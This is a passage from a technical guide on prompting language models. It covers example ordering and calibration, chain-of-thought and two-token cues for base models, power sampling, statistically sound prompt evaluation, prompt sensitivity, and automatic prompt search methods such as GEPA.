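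Labels need balancing too. Zhao and colleagues found that when one label was more common in the examples, GPT-3 predicted it too often. The effect extended beyond classification to factual questions. Given four examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 repeated one of their answers 50.2% of the time, when the correct rate was 24.7%.

A user with a large stock of solved examples can either put the same few in every prompt or retrieve the ones most similar to each new question. Chung and colleagues compared the most similar examples with the least similar ones. The similar examples were consistently better for sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types, since queries that look alike usually belong to the same type. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, the similar examples did worse than either the dissimilar ones or a set chosen without retrieval. Two geometry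 problems can share most of their wording but need different methods, so the worked solution to one may mislead the model on the other.

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* reports a larger drop in accuracy, from 68.10% to 26.50%, when retrieved examples replaced random ones. These figures come only from settings where examples were already doing harm, so they overstate the usual risk. Retrieval is still worth trying for classification, but a fixed, varied set of examples is the better starting point for reasoning tasks.

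### The order of the examples

Zhao and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-3 model in their study a two-example prompt for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The model got 88.5% right when the negative example came first, but only 51.3%, barely better than guessing, when the positive one did. With four examples, reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues studied the effect more systematically by trying all 24 orders of four film-review examples on four sizes of GPT-2 and on GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters. Larger models were often less sensitive to order, but the problem remained on some tasks. No order was generally good. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down, and the rankings of the 24 orders on the smallest and largest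 GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05.

Most of the bad orders led the model to give nearly every review the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to pick a good order without any extra labelled data. They had the model write new inputs in the style of the examples, discarded the labels it attached to them, and ran every order on these inputs. They then ranked the orders by how evenly the predicted labels were spread, measured by entropy:

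$$-\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

where p_v is the share of inputs that receive label v. On film reviews this raised the largest GPT-2 from an average of 66.8% to 81.8%, where the best possible choice of orders would have given 86.1%. The method does assume that the labels really are about equally common. If nine reviews in ten are positive, an order that produces an even split is probably a bad one.

These results describe models from 2019 and 2020, and order seems to matter less now. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 10 orders of each of 10 sets of examples, using open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and the small GPT-5 nano. Prompts held between 8 and 28 examples. Reordering a set changed accuracy by an average standard deviation of 1.97 points, and swapping in different examples changed it by 2.25. A standard deviation of two points usually puts about six points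 between the best and worst of ten orders. That is much less than the 39 points Zhao and colleagues saw, but more than enough to reverse a close comparison between two models. (The character that separates the examples can matter more. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, moved three models' scores on a general-knowledge test by 18 to 29 points by changing it.)

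Reordering examples can also have large effects on single questions even when the average stays the same. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), shuffling twelve examples left the model's average margin unchanged but shifted the margin on half of the prompts by more than one nat. A shift of one nat multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7.

Chung and colleagues found that adding examples made their order matter less on classification tasks, in line with earlier many-shot studies, but more on reasoning tasks with worked solutions. They measured the spread in accuracy across five random orders at each number of examples. They suggest that the model follows worked solutions somewhat like a course, so jumps between topics do harm. An ordering with smoother transitions between problems gained up to 5.42 points on one maths task with 64 examples.

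### Contextual calibration

Unbalanced or badly ordered examples do much of their damage by biasing the model towards a particular label, whatever the input. Zhao and colleagues found three sources of this bias in GPT-3. The model favoured labels that were common in the prompt and labels that came near the end of it. When three positive examples were followed by one negative, nearly 90% of its predictions were negative. It also favoured words that were common in its training text, and chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on the encyclopedia task, where the two were equally frequent.

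Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the lean and divides it out. The user keeps the examples exactly as they are and replaces the real input with one that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. Since there is nothing to judge, the model ought to give every label the same probability, and any departure from that is an estimate of the bias. For each real input x, with examples C, the user then divides each label's probability by the one it received for the empty input, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

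$$q(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x, C)\,/\,p(y \mid \text{empty}, C)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x, C)\,/\,p(y' \mid \text{empty}, C)}$$

Suppose that a sentiment prompt gives these invented probabilities:

| Label | Empty input | Real review | Real ÷ empty | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.875 | 0.37 |
| Negative | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.63 |

The model gave positive a probability of 80% before it saw the review and 70% afterwards, so the review was evidence for negative even though the uncalibrated answer is positive. In Bayesian terms, calibration replaces the prior that the prompt created with an even one. An even prior is wrong if the labels aren't equally common. If 80% of reviews in the real data are positive, multiplying the corrected values by 0.8 and 0.2 and rescaling gives 70% positive again, and the model's first answer was right.

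Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs with no content: "N/A", the empty string and a placeholder for a masked word. With four examples, calibration raised the full-size GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news stories into topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. With eight film-review examples, it raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.0% to 82.0%. Calibration changed only the rule for turning probabilities into an answer, leaving the weights and examples the same. Where GPT-3 already scored above 90%, the effect ranged from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 2.4.

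A good prompt still matters after calibration. Lu and colleagues found that calibration raised GPT-2's scores considerably but left large differences between different orders of the examples. The gain also depends on the empty input used. On one film-review test, calibrating with an empty string raised the score from 66.5% to 72.9%, while a string of random letters raised it to 79.3%. Later methods estimate the bias from more realistic text. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) describes one method that uses random words from the task's subject area and another that averages the model's predictions over a batch of real inputs. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) deals with labels of several tokens, whose bias earlier methods don't fully correct. If the examples change with every question, as they do with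 retrieval, the bias changes too, and *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that measuring it each time takes a lot of computation.

All of these methods need access to the model's probabilities, and *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that they need a fixed list of labels. Zhao and colleagues partly avoided the need for a fixed list by calibrating only the first token of short answers such as names and dates, because that token nearly always determined the rest of the answer. The first token of a long explanation determines far less of what follows.

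## Getting a base model to reason before it answers

A few-shot prompt usually puts each answer straight after its question. This works badly for problems that take several steps, because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, passing it once through the same stack of layers. If the answer has to come next, the model has only one pass to finish whatever it hasn't worked out while reading the question, however long the calculation is.

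Writing out the steps gets around this limit, because everything the model writes becomes part of its input. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model that had to answer at once gave 27. When it wrote the steps first, it got as far as 23 − 20 = 3 and then only had to add 3 and 6. Researchers call this intermediate reasoning a chain of thought. If z stands for the chain and a for the final answer, then

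$$p(a \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid \text{prompt}) \; p(a \mid \text{prompt}, z)$$

A user can make sound chains of reasoning more likely by choosing the prompt, the first words of the response, or the sampling method.

Extra tokens alone don't seem to improve accuracy. Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, and accuracy was about the same as with no dots. It was also about the same when the reasoning came after the answer, so the benefit of reasoning first didn't come just from bringing up relevant knowledge. The test with dots is fairly weak evidence, since ordinary text gives a model little practice at calculating while it writes dots. But it fits the simple account that a written step helps by recording a result the model can use when producing later tokens.

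### Worked reasoning and "Let's think step by step"

Chain-of-thought prompting, as Wei and colleagues introduced it, adds reasoning to the answer in each example in the prompt. They wrote eight such examples and used them for nearly all their maths tests. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the largest PaLM model scored 17.9% with ordinary examples and 56.9% with examples that included reasoning. PaLM was a base model, but the models the paper lists as GPT-3 presumably came from OpenAI's instruction-tuned InstructGPT series.

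Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more gained from the method. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often did worse than with plain examples. That threshold applied to the models of 2022, and some base models with 7 billion parameters can now reason through competition problems. Wei and colleagues also found little or no gain on problems that take a single step.

How the examples were written could matter a great deal. On a task that required tracking coin flips, the model scored 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's, against 50% without reasoning. Two authors tried their best but couldn't write examples that got a model to reverse a list of five items, while a third wrote examples that got it to do so perfectly. Without the third author's attempt, the other two could easily have concluded that the model was incapable of the task.

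Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, did without examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after "A:" and let the model write its reasoning. They then ran the model again with that reasoning in the prompt, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". Their best-known result is a rise from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, but it comes from the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. They also tested the original GPT-3:

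| Prompt | GPT-3 175B (base) | text-davinci-002 (instruction-tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3 | 17.7 |
| Eight examples without reasoning | 8.1 | 33.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0 | 78.7 |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 44.3 | 93.0 |

The phrase raised the base model's score nearly sixfold, but the model still got four in five answers wrong. With worked examples, it scored more than twice as high as with the phrase. The largest PaLM model gained more percentage points from the phrase, going from 25.5% to 66.1%. On multiple-choice questions about everyday life, text-davinci-002 did slightly worse with the phrase than without it.

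Kojima and colleagues compared other wordings on text-davinci-002. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as the bare question. "First," scored 77.3%, almost as much as "Let's think step by step", although it isn't an instruction. Both are prefills, since they come after "A:". A response that opens with "First," will probably go on to a second step.

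### Cues of two tokens

An even less informative opening can have a larger effect on a recent base model. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied Olmo-3-7B on the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. Half of its correct responses began with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of its incorrect ones. (The prompt ended without a full stop, so the model usually supplied one.) The probability of a response with opening c and continuation y is

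$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x) \; p(y \mid x, c)$$

where x is the prompt. A model may be good at continuing an opening that it doesn't often write. Prefilling fixes c, so the user gets the good continuation every time.

Wang and colleagues searched for such openings, which they call token cues, without an answer key. They used beam search, which extends many candidates one token at a time and keeps the most probable. They ranked openings by average probability over 100 maths problems and kept 20, each at most two tokens long. For each opening, they sampled 16 responses to each of 30 problems and measured how far the final answers agreed. They used entropy, as in Lu and colleagues' method for ordering examples, but here lower is better. Entropy is 0 if all 16 responses give the same answer and 1 bit if they split evenly between two. The opening with the lowest average entropy is selected.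 Agreement is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, though a model can also make the same mistake every time. Responses with no answer count as agreeing with each other, so Wang and colleagues first discarded any opening that raised the share of such responses by more than 10 percentage points.

On Olmo-3-7B the search chose a full stop and blank line, which form one token, followed by "Okay". Average entropy was 0.44 bits with this cue and 1.46 without it. On Qwen3-14B, a base model from Alibaba, with a different prompt, the search chose "Alright" and a comma. Wang and colleagues then compared each model with a version trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct final answers. These are the pass@1 scores, in per cent:

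| Test | Olmo-3-7B, no cue | Olmo-3-7B, cue | Olmo-3-7B, RL | Qwen3-14B, no cue | Qwen3-14B, cue | Qwen3-14B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | about 87 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AMC 23 (competition maths) | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
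| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

Prompting with two fixed tokens matched RL on MATH-500 for both models, but Olmo's RL version did clearly better on the harder competition problems. The cue chosen on maths also made Qwen3-14B slightly worse at programming.

In one MATH-500 problem, 834 students take music, which is two-thirds of the school, and the task is to find the total number of students. When Olmo's response opened with a single line break and "Answer", it gave 1002 and stopped after five tokens. With the cue, Olmo reasoned for 335 tokens and reached the correct answer, 1251.

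The base model could already solve 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) without the cue, and 95.4% with it, so the cue mainly made good responses more frequent. RL also raised the probability of Olmo's cue from 14% to 65%, which is relevant to the dispute over whether RL adds new abilities.

The cue lengthened Olmo's average response from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so Wang and colleagues checked whether length alone explained the gain. Some other openings produced responses about twice as long as the cue's but scored lower than using no cue. Ten openings that included random tokens also lengthened responses, but none scored above 47%. The researchers then cut off the existing responses at various lengths and counted only answers given before the cut. The cue scored higher than no cue at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards, and reached the RL version's accuracy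 at roughly half its limit.

### Turning "chicken" into a cue

The cue seems to work because of the training text. Olmo 3's mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, includes synthetic reasoning, and 83% of those pieces open with "Okay". In terms of the earlier sum over kinds of document, "Okay" after a blank line is strong evidence that the document is a piece of synthetic reasoning.

Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating part of the training with edited data. They started from the same checkpoint each time and trained on 10 billion tokens in the same order, but in one version they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. With "Chicken" prefilled after the blank line, the model trained on the original data scored 2.4% on MATH-500, and in one response it invented a problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data scored 37.2%, and it still used "chicken" for the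 bird and the food in other contexts. When they made the same edit to the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training data, the model scored 76.9% with "Chicken" prefilled, compared with 18.2% for the model trained on the unedited data.

"Okay" kept working after the researchers removed it from the mid-training data, probably because the model had learned the association in earlier training. To break that association, they took the version with "chicken" and changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. After this edit, the model responded to the "Okay" cue by writing an unrelated question, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%.

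They also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text. Accuracy with "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt rose from 6% to 17%, while "Think step by step" scored 15% on the same model. These scores are low and come from one model, so they don't establish that instructions work only by association. But they suggest that it is risky to choose an instruction solely by how clearly it describes the desired reasoning.

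### Where cues fail

Because cues depend on training data, they differ between models and even between prompts for the same model. Llama 3.1 8B scored at most 2.0% on MATH-500 with any opening tested under Olmo's prompt. The search's agreement score favored the end-of-document token, because responses that all stop immediately are identical. The filter for missing answers did little to prevent this, because 94% of Llama's ordinary responses already lacked an answer. Four worked examples raised Llama's score to 18.7%, but adding a cue to them lowered it.

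A cue can also add almost nothing when the prompt already contains worked examples. On SmolLM3-3B, a small base model from Hugging Face, a cue raised accuracy from 19.3% to 50.6% under a zero-shot prompt, but only from 38.0% to 38.2% under a prompt with four worked examples. The four Olmo and Qwen3 base models that Wang and colleagues tested still gained 16 to 43 points from the cue under the same four-example prompt.

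Most post-trained models gained little, presumably because they already open their responses in a useful way. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct went from 92.1% to 93.7%, and the version trained to reason at length didn't improve. Two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off were exceptions, gaining six or seven points while writing about twice as much. The largest effects may be specific to base models like Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, whose training data contains a lot of synthetic reasoning with similar openings.

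### Changing how the program samples

The simplest sampling method, called self-consistency, is to generate several chains and take the most common final answer. In terms of the first equation, the vote estimates which answer has the largest total probability over all chains. With 40 chains per problem, Kojima and colleagues raised the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K from 43.0% to 70.1%. But voting requires generating more tokens. Wang and colleagues found that without a cue, Olmo-3-7B needed nine responses, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match one response with the cue.

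Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, return a single response but choose it differently. They aim to sample from a power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole response x to a power α and rescales:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{p(x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^{\alpha}}$$

At α = 4, the value they used, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The idea is that responses to which a model assigns higher probability are correct more often.

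Lowering the temperature has a similar aim but isn't equivalent, because it sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solution can start in two ways. Start A has a probability of 40% and leads to a single continuation. Start B has 60%, split evenly between three continuations. With α = 2, or a temperature of 0.5, the two methods weight the starts as follows:

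| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B | Chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 31% |
| Power distribution | 0.4² = 0.16 | 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 | 57% |

Low temperature favours B, the more probable first step, while the power distribution favours A, which leads to the most probable complete solution. Karan and Du argue that this matters for reasoning, where a probable early step can lead only to improbable continuations.

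No program can add up the denominator over every possible response. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. The program first writes a block of 192 tokens. It picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything from there to the end of the block. It then replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability

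$$\min\left\{1, \; \frac{p(x')^{\alpha} \; q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha} \; q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. The q terms correct for the fact that the proposals themselves favour some texts over others. After ten attempts the program adds another block and repeats the process, and a rewrite can reach back into earlier blocks. No step checks whether the answer is right.

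These are some of the results for two Qwen base models, where the RL versions had trained on maths problems:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 49.8 | 32.9 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 70.6 | 62.2 |
| RL | 78.5 | 53.7 | 74.0 | 56.1 |

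Power sampling came within four points of RL on maths and beat it on programming. But most of the improvement over ordinary sampling came from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute. On MATH-500, lowering the temperature accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The paper's largest lead over RL, about 60 points on programming, is less impressive because it comes from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which isn't a true base model and whose programming score fell during RL.

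Power sampling takes considerably more computation than ordinary sampling. It generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens, where T is the length of the response in tokens, B is the number of tokens per block, and N is the number of attempts per block. For Karan and Du's average response of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many. The multiplier grows with length, so a response of 6,700 tokens, the average for Olmo-3-7B with its cue, would need about 87 times as many with the same settings.

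Later methods make this sampling faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same distribution but develops candidates in parallel, and reports similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on places where the model is uncertain, since rewriting predictable text rarely changes anything.

Speed doesn't help when the most probable text is bad, and a method that favours probable text can favour loops, as greedy decoding does. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the method scored 10.0%, the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and slightly less than greedy decoding. On 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.75%, compared with 9.58% for sampling and 13.33% for greedy decoding. Across the AIME problems, the share of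 responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

### What to try first

It makes sense to start with the cheapest methods and to check each one on a few dozen problems with known answers.

| Order | Method | Extra cost | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask for step-by-step reasoning, at a low temperature and with room for a long response | Longer responses | The model restates the question, answers at once, or passes the right answer and changes it |
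| 2 | Prefill a likely cue, such as a blank line and "Okay", or "Alright," | Usually longer responses | More missing answers, or responses that run to the length limit |
| 3 | Add four to eight examples with worked reasoning | Writing the solutions, and a longer prompt | Fluent steps that don't follow from one another, or a lower score than without examples |
| 4 | Search for a cue by answer agreement | About 9,600 sampled responses, once per model and prompt | Answers that agree but are wrong or missing |
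| 5 | Take a vote over several responses | As many times the tokens as there are responses | The same wrong answer keeps winning |
| 6 | Use power sampling | About nine times the tokens for a short solution, and far more for a long one | Repetition and unfinished responses |

Trying a few familiar cues by hand is worthwhile even if a full search will follow. On SmolLM3-3B, Wang and colleagues' search never proposed "Okay", although that word begins the model's synthetic reasoning. "Okay" raised accuracy on HumanEval from 17.2% to 45.8%, while the cue the search had selected on maths problems raised it to only 21.8%.

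A cue also has to come early in the response. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of Olmo-3-7B's responses, accuracy on MATH-500 was about 70%. When they inserted it at the start of the third, fourth, fifth or sixth paragraph, accuracy was between 23% and 30%, below the 38% the model scored in that test with no cue.

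## Testing a prompt and searching for a better one

A few dozen problems with known answers are enough to identify a prompt that doesn't work at all, but too few to tell which of two reasonable prompts is better. If a prompt's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 40 problems has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily score 63% or 77%.

### How much data a test needs

To test a prompt properly, a user collects inputs like those it will face in use, decides what counts as correct before reading any outputs, and samples several answers to each input. Let pᵢ be the probability of a correct answer on input i. With N inputs and m answers to each, the variance of the average score is

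$$\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{N} + \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{N m}$$

Sampling more answers per input shrinks only the second term. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the inputs and a 50% chance on the rest. With 40 inputs, sampling five answers to each instead of one cuts the standard error from 7.2 percentage points to 4.3. Spending the same 200 answers on 200 different inputs would cut it to 3.2. New inputs reduce the error more than repeated answers do, but repeated answers are useful when labelled inputs are scarce.

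Two prompts should be tested on the same inputs, because only inputs where one succeeds and the other fails show a difference between them. If a fifth of the inputs are like this, the measured difference in success rate between two equally good prompts has a standard error of about √(0.2/N), where N is the number of inputs. That is 7 percentage points with 40 inputs and 2.2 with 400.

### Why the winning prompt disappoints

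Choosing the highest scorer from many prompts adds a bias, because the winner is likely to have been lucky. If K prompts all have true accuracy p and their errors on n inputs are independent, the best score exceeds p by about

$$\kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where κ_K is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. With a true accuracy of 60%, the winner's expected score is:

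| Prompts tried | Tested on 25 inputs | Tested on 400 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% |
| 16 | 77% | 64% |

All sixteen prompts in this example are equally good, but when the test has 25 inputs, the top scorer looks 17 points better than it is. In practice the bias is usually smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same inputs and tend to fail on the same hard ones. If the prompts do differ in quality, part of the top prompt's lead is real.

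The remedy is to divide the data into three sets. The user reads failures and revises prompts on a training set, chooses between prompts on a validation set, and scores the chosen prompt once on a test set not used for revising or choosing prompts.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured what happens without this last step. They had instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, and kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a selection set. With 16 selection inputs, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out inputs. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. In a further test, Qwen3.5-4B started from an instruction that was already good. With 16 selection inputs, the reported gains on two classification tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

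Other work has found similar gaps. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) optimised prompts for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 Mini on five benchmarks, with average gains of 7.9 points on validation data and 5.2 on held-out tests. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tested 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments. The best one gained 1.9 points on the worst-served group, less than the roughly 2.7 points expected from the best of 36 by chance alone. On a different dataset, the best gain was 2.7 times the chance level, so the winning prompt is sometimes a real improvement.

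Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on just 64 fresh inputs was enough to remove the average bias, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

### Choosing a prompt with only five examples

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that researchers had often used many labelled examples to choose a few-shot prompt, even though the method is attractive because it seems to need hardly any. Brown and colleagues, for instance, had tried different phrasings and numbers of examples to raise GPT-3's validation accuracy.

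Perez and colleagues tested prompt selection when the only labelled data are the examples in the prompt. They used nine base models, from a small version of GPT-2 to the full GPT-3, and 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. Each kind of fact had about 12 candidate wordings and five examples. They mainly used cross-validation, in which they hid one example at a time, put the other four in the prompt, and measured how much probability the model gave to the hidden answer. They then chose the wording with the best average. They also tried having the model predict each example from only the ones before it.

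Both methods did slightly better than picking a wording at random. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. With the full GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, versus 9% for a random pick. Choosing a prompt this way also had about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by around 13% relative to the average prompt. Having up to 40 examples didn't clearly help the models with 6.7 billion parameters or fewer.

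The shortfall of 5 to 7 points is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers picked the "best" wording by its test scores, and luck helps whichever wording scores highest. But the choice is unreliable even without that comparison. With five labelled examples, a user should probably put them in the prompt, use judgement to frame it, and collect more data before trusting any ranking.

### Scores across equivalent wordings

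Even a large test measures only the exact text the user tried. In 2024 Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, which varies a prompt's separators, capital letters and spacing without changing its meaning. They found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between equivalent formats, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026).

In a 2025 study, Su and colleagues tried 30 characters as the separator between examples in prompts for instruction-tuned models. GPT-4o scored 78.6% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with "@" between examples and 33.0% with "?". Its average across separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so 33.0% was an outlier. Llama 3.1 70B was as sensitive to the choice of separator as the 8B version. Telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct which separator the prompt used raised its score by 14.2 points.

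Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models, including the post-trained Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks without examples. They changed the text in ways that left the right answer the same. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in points, from the original text to the most harmful change of each kind:

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | Added personas, emotion or explanation | Paraphrases |
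|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions did little harm except to GPT-5, but GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions more standard than a person would. Picking the most harmful change also overstates the damage a little, for the same reason that picking the best prompt overstates the gain. Still, a single change reordered the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

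Reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to reason, the most damaging word-level changes still lowered its score by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without reasoning. In a small test, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 points, the largest such drop among the frontier systems tested.

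Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for a cause inside small models, including the base models Pythia and GPT-2. If h is the model's internal state, the change in an answer's log-probability between two similar wordings is approximately bounded by

$$|\Delta \log p| \lesssim \|\nabla_h \log p\| \times \|\Delta h\|$$

The first factor is how steeply the log-probability responds to the internal state, and the second is how far apart the two wordings are. In Llama 3.2 3B, that distance grew from near zero to about 70 across the layers. This doesn't prove much by itself, because a large bound allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one. Liu and Chu got better evidence by forcing the distance to zero at a chosen layer, which made the model less sensitive to wording.

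Sadrieh tried to train away the sensitivity to phrasing. The usual approach is to fine-tune a model on several phrasings of each instruction. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the trained parameters, at least two phrasings pushed the value in opposite directions, and averaging these updates cancelled about a fifth of their size. In models whose weights were all trained, two methods that resolve such conflicts before updating the weights nearly halved the variation between phrasings on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Training on more phrasings raised accuracy most but didn't reliably reduce the variation.

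The same thesis found that a wording is rarely the best or worst on every example. On average, 54% of the variation on individual examples came from how a particular wording combined with a particular example. Switching prompts can therefore change many of the answers without changing the average score much.

Anyone who can't retrain the model can take the easy precaution of reporting a range of scores. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) used one fixed prompt and three neutral paraphrases for every task and model, and reported the lowest and highest scores. Writing the paraphrases before seeing any results keeps this from becoming another search for the best prompt.

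### How automatic prompt search works

Programs can carry out the search too. Most current methods use a second language model, the proposer, in a loop:

1. Run the current prompt on training inputs and collect the failures.
2. Show the proposer the prompt and the failures, and ask it for revised prompts.
3. Score the revisions on validation inputs and keep the best.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then score the final prompt on test inputs.

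*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) ran three rounds of such a loop, using 100 to 300 examples split equally between training and validation.

*PIAST* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2025) traces how these methods developed. AutoPrompt (2020) used gradients to choose the individual tokens of a prompt. APE (2022) had a language model write many instructions and kept the highest-scoring one without revising it. In 2023, APO added written criticism of each prompt's mistakes, and EvoPrompt combined and mutated prompts over generations. The search for token cues described in the previous section is related and works directly on a base model.

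GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) changes the loop in two ways. The proposer reads a full record of each attempt, including the model's reasoning and any error messages, to work out which instruction was missing. A revised prompt must also beat the prompt it came from on a small batch of training inputs before GEPA scores it on the validation set.

To choose a prompt to revise, GEPA first keeps those that achieve the best score on at least one validation input and removes any that another prompt makes redundant. It then picks one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to the number of inputs on which it has the best score. GEPA can therefore build on a prompt with a mediocre average, which may contain the only instruction that solves a certain kind of problem. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA averaged 61.3%, compared with 54.9% when it always revised the prompt with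 the highest average.

### GEPA and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, which changes the weights instead of the prompt. These are test scores for Qwen3 8B, used as a post-trained model:

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
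| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. GEPA's largest lead was on HotpotQA, where its prompt included an instruction to use the second search to look for what the first one missed. That rule fits in one sentence of a prompt, but a model trained with reinforcement learning has to learn it from scores. GRPO did better on AIME, where there may be no such rule to state.

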